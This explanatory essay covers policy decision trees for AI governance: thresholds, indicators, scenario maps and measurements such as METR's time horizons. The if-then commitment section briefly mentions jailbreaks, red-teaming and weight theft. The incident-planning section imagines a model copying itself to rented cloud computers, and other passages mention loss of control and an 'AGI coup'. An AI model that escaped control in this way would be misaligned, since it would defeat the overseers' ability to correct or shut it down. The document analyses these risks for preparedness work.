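# Policy Decision Trees for AI: Tying Government Responses to Measurable Thresholds in Advance

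## What a policy decision tree is and what it replaces

A policy decision tree for artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan that lists the courses AI development could take, the observations that would tell them apart, and the response a government has chosen in advance for each. The name comes from the branching diagrams that business schools use to teach decisions under uncertainty. The best-known pieces of such a tree so far are AI companies' promises to take certain precautions if their own models turn out to have certain capabilities. A government's tree would cover far more possible developments, and its responses could have the force of law.

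The case for drawing up a policy decision tree starts with the fact that AI changes faster than legislatures act, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates increase the effective computing power behind a leading model about tenfold a year. A 2024 commentary in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, supposed that a law might take 24 months to arrive after a warning sign. By then the leading models would have roughly a hundred times the effective computing power of the ones that prompted the law. This estimate is crude, since the rates date from 2023 and a hundredfold increase in computing power does not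 mean a hundredfold increase in danger. Passing the law is also only part of the delay. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that hiring scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years too. A decision tree is an attempt to do this slow work before anyone knows which course AI will take.

### The parts of the tree

An ordinary decision tree branches at two kinds of points: choices the decision maker makes and events outside their control. *Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (Magee, 1964), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, gives the example of a chemical company that chooses between building a small plant and a large one, after which the market turns out to be big or disappointing. *Introduction to Decision Trees*, a teaching text, calls the points where events occur event nodes and requires that the branches leaving each one be mutually exclusive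 and together cover every possibility.

Some branches in a decision tree for AI depend on events in the world, such as how difficult the science turns out to be, what companies build and what rival states do. Others depend on what the government chooses to permit, restrict, inspect or pay for. A path is a sequence of these events and choices, starting from today. Each path leads to an end state, which is a lasting outcome that would call for a different policy from the other outcomes. Two outcomes that call for the same policy can share a branch, even if living through them would be very different.

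Nobody can directly observe which path the world is on, so the tree needs measurable indicators of it, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. A threshold is the value of an indicator that should trigger a response. An automatic trigger brings the response into force without a new decision, while a reassessment trigger requires officials to review the policy but lets them leave it unchanged. In both cases, the lead time runs from when the threshold is crossed to when the response takes effect. A response that takes two years to set up may need a threshold that is crossed two years before the danger arrives.

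A policy, in the narrow sense used here, is a rule that sets what officials do based on what they observe. Suppose a yearly test of the leading models can come back clear, borderline or alarming, and a government can either permit their release or withhold it. There are eight possible policies, because each policy assigns one of the two actions to each of the three results (2 × 2 × 2). Two of them, always permit and always withhold, ignore the test. Only two of the other six make much sense: withholding release only if the result is alarming, or withholding it if the result is borderline or alarming. Choosing between those two means choosing the threshold for withholding release.

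The textbook method also needs probabilities. The analyst assigns one to every event branch, puts a value on every end point, and works backwards from the end points, picking the action with the highest expected value at each decision point (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability given what has happened so far). The choice at a decision point doesn't depend on how likely that point was to be reached. So people who disagree about whether a dangerous model will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. This attracted Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) to the approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Forecasts still matter, though, because some responses need inspectors or secure facilities that take years to prepare, and whether to pay for them early depends on the disputed probability that a dangerous model will arrive.

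Covering every possibility is harder still. The policy analyst Warren Walker warned in a farewell lecture at Delft that planners who draw up a set of futures cannot know whether it covers 95% of what might happen or some other share (Walker 2011, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*). He was speaking of planning in general. A careful drafter would add a branch for "none of these", but about the only response anyone can write for it in advance is a review.

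### One branch in full: the weapons adviser

In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky worked through a single branch of a policy decision tree. He calls it an if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI system has a stated capability, stated safeguards or limits will apply. Karnofsky was already an advocate of the idea, having helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop it in 2023 and argue for it in public.

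Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still also want to. The worry in his example is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser, diagnosing the fault from a photograph of someone's work in progress, so that lack of expertise would no longer be a barrier for anyone with access to the model.

Karnofsky calls the threshold a tripwire. A model crosses it once it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes the person as having a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives more than 10% as an example of a substantial chance. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one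 point of reference.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold takes a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The ideal evaluation would be a trial in which determined novices try to make the weapon with the model's help while a control group tries without it. That trial would be too dangerous to run, so evaluators use substitutes. Volunteers in a laboratory can attempt the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert can also play the part of a future model over a chat channel. This shows where novices get stuck, though it doesn't test any actual model, and the transcripts can be used to develop quicker tests. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions about chemistry and biology, and most testing at the time was roughly like this.

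Answering those questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of bench work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to manage the coaching, but doing well is only weak evidence that it could. For models that do well, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals" later that year in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. These are the hardest tests anyone could in principle run, such as having the model walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model might pass and still lack the real capability, but no practical test would remain to show this, so he argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

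The "then" half has two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and must store it so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both requirements matter because users can "jailbreak" a model by writing prompts that get around its refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, checks the first requirement by trying to extract dangerous help. The safeguards pass only if the team fails. A developer that cannot meet the requirements may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show the capability is near.

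This is still incomplete as a branch of a government's decision tree. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that a developer's thresholds trigger only the developer's own measures. Somebody in government has to be able to verify the result, compel an unwilling company to comply, and act if the safeguards fail. The format also doesn't suit every risk. Karnofsky concedes that harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

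### Forecasts, scenarios, incident plans and fixed rules

Several more familiar documents resemble a policy decision tree but lack some part of it. A forecast, for example, gives a date or a probability for what will happen but doesn't include a response. The drafter of a tree has to write a response even for branches that look unlikely, but doesn't have to predict when any of them will happen.

A scenario exercise describes a few possible worlds. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt and Segal set out four worlds for 2035 and surveyed foreign-policy experts. Such work can supply end states for a decision tree, but a minister would still need to know which measurement would show that one of the four was approaching, and what to do then.

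An incident-response plan does contain responses, but it starts only after something has gone wrong. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, imagine a model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A tree needs to specify, at the ends of its worst-case branches, who would detect such a model, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power could shut it down. But most of a tree's thresholds come earlier and are based on what models can do, before an incident has happened.

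A fixed regulation imposes the same duty whatever officials observe. Winter and Bullock cite as a cautionary example the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The distinction between a fixed regulation and a decision tree is blurry, however. A statute that imposes duties only on models above a certain training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP) already amounts to a tree with one branch.

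### Predict, then act; or monitor and adapt

In most planning, the planner predicts what the future will be like and picks the policy that does best in it. This can work very well when the future resembles the past, as Walker saw in the early 1970s, when RAND analysts studied fire alarms in the Bronx. They used records from 1967 to 1969 to predict that fewer than 0.5% of the alarms from one street box would be for structural fires, compared with almost 32% from another box three blocks away. In 1970, the two boxes had about the same number of alarms, but none from the first were for structural fires, while 25 from the second were. The fire department began sending fewer crews to boxes like the first and more to boxes like the second. Walker noted that this policy would have worked badly if the pattern of alarms had been changing from year to year.

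Pandemic planning in the UK is an example of this failure. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, and the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

The alternative is to monitor and adapt. Walker gives the example of an airport that builds a new runway without knowing how demand will grow. The planners list the ways the runway could prove a mistake, choose "signposts" to watch (indicators, in the terms used here) and set "triggers" (thresholds) at which the plan changes. If demand far exceeds expectations, cargo flights might move to neighbouring airports under an arrangement made years before. That arrangement costs little to draw up, and the airport may never need it. Flood planners in the Netherlands and on the Thames have used this approach. The evidence that it beats ordinary planning is weaker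 than its popularity suggests. Walker admitted that watching one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs in parallel. He also warned that existing law often did not support policies triggered by outside events, which is a problem for a government's AI tree from the first branch.

Monitoring and revising cost money too, and not every problem warrants them. The introduction to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), which Marchau edited with Walker and others, reserves such methods for cases where the uncertainty is deep, the system complex and the policy options many. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* page defines uncertainty as deep when experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Only parts of AI policy fit that description. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025)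 listed scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and privacy violations among the harms already occurring. It listed large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which there was only partial evidence and expert predictions differed widely. A legislature can use ordinary means to deal with the first group and a policy decision tree for the second.

### Where the idea came from

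The oldest part of a policy decision tree is the diagram, which comes from decision analysis. Raiffa recalls in *Decision Analysis* that the field grew out of operations research, the mathematics of running military and industrial systems. Methods for planning under deep uncertainty followed in the early 2000s. Karnofsky dates the first major discussion of AI tripwires to late 2023, when companies began publishing safety policies with thresholds. The early policies differed in how much they decided in advance. OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind's, published in 2024, named dangerous capability levels but left the matching safeguards to be decided case by case.

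Bengio and colleagues extended the idea to governments in a May 2024 paper in *Science*. They wanted policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements if AI advanced rapidly and looser ones if progress slowed. They proposed that companies' if-then commitments fill the gap until regulation was ready.

Four months later, Bommasani and colleagues proposed something similar from a more cautious starting point. They held that far-reaching AI laws should meet a high standard of evidence, and called for a "blueprint" matching conditions that might arise, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both papers. *Transformer* noted the resemblance to if-then commitments at the time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) called the group's milestones,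 including the blueprint, "unworkably vague". The criticism is fair up to a point, since the 2024 call did not fill in any conditions or responses. It also left room for dispute over what evidence should count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepted not only observed harm but also modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, the kinds of evidence a threshold must rest on if it is to operate before anyone gets hurt.

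### The rival approaches

Some people would act now, without waiting for any threshold of danger. *Taking control* (2023), for example, proposed a worldwide ban on training AI systems with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT by its estimate. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, but choose a response only once the need for one is clear. A more modest version of the tree keeps the indicators and thresholds, but crossing a threshold only obliges officials to conduct a review. Reactive policy sets no responses in advance and deals with harms as they appear. It resembles the "permissionless innovation" that Bullock (2026) describes, in which the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards.

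## How possible end states and paths of AI development are mapped

Drafting a policy decision tree begins with the end states that AI development might reach. Several groups have published sets of these, which they call scenarios, futures or worlds. The most systematic sets come from morphological analysis, which reduces a messy problem to a few uncertain factors and considers every combination of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used this technique in *The future of AI* to produce five scenarios, which it finished in April 2025. It also published an account of each step.

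### From uncertainties to paths

CFG began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI policy, investment or research, and cut them to nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and a public backlash because it would matter mainly by making a slowdown or a treaty more likely. CFG then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no statement. For example, the statement about AI research automation (the use of AI systems to develop better ones) is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold.

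Nine yes-or-no statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, some of which are incoherent. For example, an American company can't be a year ahead of every competitor while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. But CFG relied on judgement for much of the pruning. It discarded futures with an escalating US–China AI race but no AI research automation, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such automation. Three months later, Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, wrote that Beijing and Washington had already made AI leadership a strategic imperative. That falls short of CFG's definition of a race, which requires big state projects on both sides, but it makes the discarded futures look quite possible.

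CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. It wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, but it didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. A government using the scenarios to decide whether to restrict open-weight models should know that they leave out this possibility.

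CFG then grouped what remained into about ten narratives, merging variants that would not change a decision. After expert review, it had five scenarios with two endings each. The UK Government Office for Science describes a shorter process in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For its original set, created in 2023, it defined five axes, whose extremes gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Neither group gave its scenarios probabilities, so planners who want to calculate expected values have to supply their own.

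An end state is of little use without a path to it, so CFG wrote its scenarios year by year. Some share an opening until an event separates them. In the Plateau scenario, progress slows during 2026 as developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash and AI becomes one more useful tool. If it succeeds, a rival matches the result within four months and releases its model's weights. By December a research collective has broken the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban the open release of such models in 2028, but nobody can recall the weights already released.

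The paths divide according to the result of that training run. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises built around similar moments, in which participants faced a crisis that was also a signpost on a path to a future transformed by AI.

### What the main maps include and leave out

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) maps eight outcomes of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The outcomes differ by whether a single actor leads development or several race closely, and by whether the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development halts. If one actor leads, the four outcomes are American primacy as in the 1990s, Chinese dominance, an "AGI coup",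 and a war that stops development. If several race, they are a leading coalition of democracies, a second Cold War, a "wild frontier" where neither side benefits, and a halt.

Pavel and colleagues chose these outcomes for their impact rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews. They assumed from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so the map has no branch for a plateau. It also has no separate branch for the US and its rivals both gaining at everyone else's expense, which a government in Europe or Africa might well want to plan for. The map's main strength is that Pavel and colleagues spell out what their outcomes depend on. The coalition of democracies, for instance, requires AGI that people can control and allies that keep cooperating on chip controls. Officials could monitor whether that cooperation continues.

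*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, maps possible AI futures along three axes. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who has built AI systems for the government. The first axis is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for an extended period. The second is whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and the third is whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. The answers combine into eight worlds, and the essay sketches a US policy for each. None of the axes separates safe from dangerous superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding that distinction if superintelligence turns out to be within reach, but that could be late to start preparing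 for the dangerous kind.

The Government Office for Science now uses six axes: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Its five scenarios are grouped by the speed of progress, which slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. This map covers jobs much more fully than the other maps do. In Transformation Economy, for instance, UK unemployment reaches recession levels while most of the profits go abroad.

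The scenarios exclude any action by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them. A decision tree based on them would have to add the government's choices. The real future could also mix several of these scenarios or move from one to another. CFG's five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) vary mainly in how fast AI improves and how far one actor dominates. They include treaties and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, but treat unemployment as a consequence rather than a factor that defines them.

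Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, describes four scenarios of a different kind, defined largely by what governments do: countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually use them; the US runs a national project to get ahead; governments continue with light regulation; or states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Most of these belong at the choice points of a decision tree, because a government can't wait to see which one occurs when its own decision helps determine the outcome.

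### When two futures need separate branches

Each additional yes-or-no axis doubles the number of combinations, so drafters need a test for when to stop adding axes. A useful one is to give two futures separate branches only if they call for different actions and officials could tell them apart early enough for the response to take effect. In CFG's Plateau story, everyone learns in 2027 whether FrontierAI's training run succeeded, but a government that starts drafting a ban on open releases then has only about four months before a rival matches the result. It would need to have the ban ready before anyone knew the outcome.

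Sullivan and Feldman's map is a good one to try this on, because it comes with policies attached.

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main elements of US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Possible crash programme, strictest export controls, talks on mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, share selectively with allies |
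| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, build up resilience, cooperate against rogue actors |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Sustained research, export controls, fast adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and shared prosperity, spread vetted systems |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Keep pace in research, spread American systems abroad quickly, often as open models |
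| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Spread American systems abroad, mostly as open models, with less public spending |

Worlds Seven and Eight can merge because they call for such similar actions. In both, the US tries to get its systems adopted abroad before China's. The main difference is how much public money goes into research, and officials can adjust that amount without a separate branch.

Worlds Three and Four merge because officials might not be able to tell them apart. Sullivan and Feldman think the case for holding back is somewhat stronger when China isn't racing, but they warn that China could race in secret. Where copying is easy, a secret competitor could catch up quickly, perhaps before anyone noticed. A cautious government would therefore choose the defensive race in both worlds.

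Worlds One and Two need to be treated separately because World One might justify a new Manhattan Project, whereas in World Two the US could slow down on its own. A Chinese push for the frontier would involve massive training runs, and the essay lists shifts in Chinese investment among the signals that intelligence agencies should track. World Two might be a temporary stage rather than an end state, however, since the essay predicts that China will start racing as soon as the US reaches superintelligence. Worlds Five and Six also need separate treatment because in Five the US should spread its systems before Chinese ones take hold, while in Six it has time to make sure they are safe.

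This leaves six branches, and China's intentions matter only in those where copying is hard. Someone considering different policies would merge different worlds. The distinction between superintelligence and a plateau is the most important on the map, but it could also fail the test, because a year without progress might be only a pause, and by the time superintelligence was certain, it could be too late for a crash programme. If no indicator separates the two early enough, the government needs a single plan that is acceptable in either case.

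Which branches merge also depends on who is deciding. The Government Office for Science reports that the UK health department kept only the three faster scenarios, taking advanced AI as a given and asking how the health system would use it. That simplifies the work but is risky, because in the Slow Burn scenario public opposition deters the use of AI in healthcare, and a department that had spent heavily on it might regret doing so. The distinctions between scenarios may matter less for planning emergency responses. Mengesha and colleagues judged that every crisis in their collection could happen in at least two of the five UK scenarios, so officials can prepare before they know which scenario they are in.

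### Planning for the wrong scenarios

In the mid-2000s, US emergency planners worked from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The government used these scenarios to list the capabilities it needed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this skewed the list towards terrorism, and the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

To limit bias, Mengesha and colleagues announce the axes first and then find a scenario for every combination. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The choice of axes can still introduce bias, but critics can at least see it. Bias can also enter when several scenarios fit the same combination, since they picked the more severe ones. They acknowledge that their collection suits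 Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

Before Covid-19, Britain prepared for a pandemic, but not for one in which isolating the sick isn't enough. A map of possible pandemics would have needed an axis for symptomless spread, but because planners assumed influenza, they never had to consider it. Planners can look for axes for AI by asking what would make a planned response fail. Some futures may be excluded before this step, since the UK's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it rates below a 1-in-100,000 chance per year.

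Mapping the right trend may not be enough either. Chorev and Predd argue that US leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because people tend to forget the worrying trends that came to nothing. The argument is still a reason to extend each path to an outcome that would badly strain the government's plans.

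AI scenarios also go out of date quickly. The UK's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science had merged two of its five scenarios into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth, partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It had also lowered the safety score of the scenario that became Take-Off from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale.

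### Scenario scrutiny

Even when the possible paths of AI development are mapped well, a policy can fail if nobody has worked through what would happen once it was adopted. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

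The group found a gap in its own plan while writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. It realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, much of which did not exist. The group added a crash programme to develop this technology earlier in the story and changed its current policy priorities. In a decision tree, the threshold for starting work on verification therefore has to come well before the threshold for a pause.

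AI Futures gives other examples of what the exercise can expose. People who want the US to win the race to AGI often can't say what the country should do with a year's lead. Making developers legally liable for harm also does little in a story where a company suspects it can't control its most powerful model but has a Chinese rival two months behind. The group accepts that liability might help in other futures, such as those where the danger comes from malicious users. The proposer should then describe one of those futures and estimate how likely it is.

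The evidence for scenario scrutiny is mostly the group's own experience. The method's obvious weakness is that a story follows one path, and people tend to think events are more likely once they have imagined them in detail. One reader also objected that some leaders act on whim rather than in their country's interest. AI Futures treats a convincing story as a minimum requirement and recommends writing several with different starting conditions. For a decision tree, that would mean writing at least one story for each major branch.

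### Which branches 2026 has closed

AI did not stall in 2026 as it does in CFG's Plateau story, where agents keep losing track of long tasks and investment dries up. The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. In March 2024, those tasks took a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they took 12 hours, which means their length doubled roughly every three months. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. AI does unusually well at software, so these figures can't show equal progress everywhere, but they are enough to rule out the early plateau.

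AI progress could still level off later. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* considers it plausible that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and its range of outcomes for 2030 includes capabilities close to today's. The UK replaced a scenario called AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, in which progress slows only after 2028. By then, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, and some junior office jobs have gone. A government that had planned to do nothing if AI levelled off would need a different plan for Slow Burn.

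## Which measurements can show the path AI is on

An indicator in a policy decision tree must meet four requirements. It must change early enough for the response to take effect before the harm occurs. Its value must differ from one branch to another. Whoever has to act must be able to observe it. And it must keep measuring the same thing once a restriction or subsidy depends on it, because people then have a reason to influence the result.

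An indicator can change dramatically without showing which path AI is on. In the UK's Slow Burn scenario, AI improves quickly until about 2028 and then slows, while in Take-Off it accelerates. Suppose rapid progress in 2026 had an 80% chance on the path to Take-Off and a 70% chance on the path to Slow Burn. Someone who thought the two paths equally likely should then respond to rapid progress by raising the probability of Take-Off only from 50% to 80/(80 + 70), or 53%. Evidence about the cause of the progress, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development, would distinguish the two paths much better.

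### RAND's table and its matching rule

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching five domains, each chosen because it bears on a dispute about where AI is heading. Research automation, for example, bears on whether AI could shorten the time until much more powerful systems arrive. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under human direction and review.

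| Domain | What to monitor | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning tests that reward generalisation over memory | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on more novel ones |
| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI does; its part in new research directions | Large reported productivity gains, but humans still set research strategy |
| Economic utility | Productivity by skill level, depth of adoption, national statistics | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national statistics |
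| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether more computing power still buys more capability | Leading runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

The report also matches policies to indicators. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it yet. Officials therefore need to see test results before a model is released. Economic measures can follow observed economic effects, such as changes in wages and productivity. Support for research and training should continue whatever the indicators show, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

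The economic half of the rule works only if disruption is gradual. Sarma and colleagues accept that AI could displace workers too suddenly for retraining to help, and that governments need years to prepare better unemployment insurance. It may be sensible to wait for the indicator before activating such a programme, but the programme should already be built by then. On the security half, a capability that looks alarming in a test may change little if attackers face other obstacles.

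Sarma and colleagues would use their indicators to trigger reassessment, and they warn against automatic triggers. They note that policy hardly changed after AI passed professional exams, partly because people disputed what the milestone meant. But no government had tied a response to those exams in advance, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if one had.

### Training compute and investment

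Training compute is the earliest indicator. A developer needs chips and electricity before it can begin a large training run, so officials could learn of the run before the model exists. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most robust signals and cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Compute is an incomplete measure of a model's capability, which also depends on algorithms. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Bengio and colleagues reported in 2023, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model.

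Investment reflects what people with money at stake expect. A collapse in investment would be an early sign of a plateau like the one in CFG's scenario. But investors respond to forecasts as well as to results, so a government that treats investment as independent confirmation of a forecast may be counting the same opinion twice.

Revenue is harder to inflate with optimism, but aggregate figures can mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, the total's growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

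### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. It is cheap to run and easy to understand, but it stops being informative once most models do well. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so their results barely distinguished them.

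The fluid-intelligence row of RAND's table is outdated in the same way. It cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation, as a test on which models were well below experts. Elsewhere in the report, Sarma and colleagues give scores for 20 February 2026 of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They say it is unclear whether these scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better techniques for that kind of puzzle. A government would need to know which, because only better reasoning would carry over to the tasks it cares about.

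### METR's time horizon

METR introduced a more intuitive scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at much longer ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours or can do everything a person does in a long day.

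METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the tasks were revised, the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The time horizon separates a plateau from continued progress more clearly than most indicators, as long as the test includes tasks that the best models can't do.

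In early 2026, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months. An official who wanted to know when models could handle a 40-hour task could not have told from this result whether they already could or were ten months away from it.

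METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these may show which branch AI is on better than another doubling of the time horizon in coding would, because AI would need judgement about what to try next to run research by itself.

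How far the time horizon applies to real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with a benchmark horizon of a working month (160 hours) would manage only about five hours of the company's research work. The comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But a law referring to "tasks that take a month" would have to specify whose tasks it means.

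### Measuring AI research automation

AI research automation could show which branch AI is on better than any other indicator, because it bears directly on whether progress will accelerate, but it is hard to measure. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants agreed that leading companies were already using AI to build better AI, especially for engineering work such as writing code and finding bugs. One company employee described generating about a thousand training environments with internal tools. Participants disagreed about whether the process would accelerate or plateau, and new data might not resolve the disagreement because the two camps had different assumptions about how research works.

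The simplest way to measure AI's path is to ask researchers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

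Experiments avoid relying on people's impressions, but they require some developers to work without AI so that its effect can be measured. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low as a result, and this bias gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

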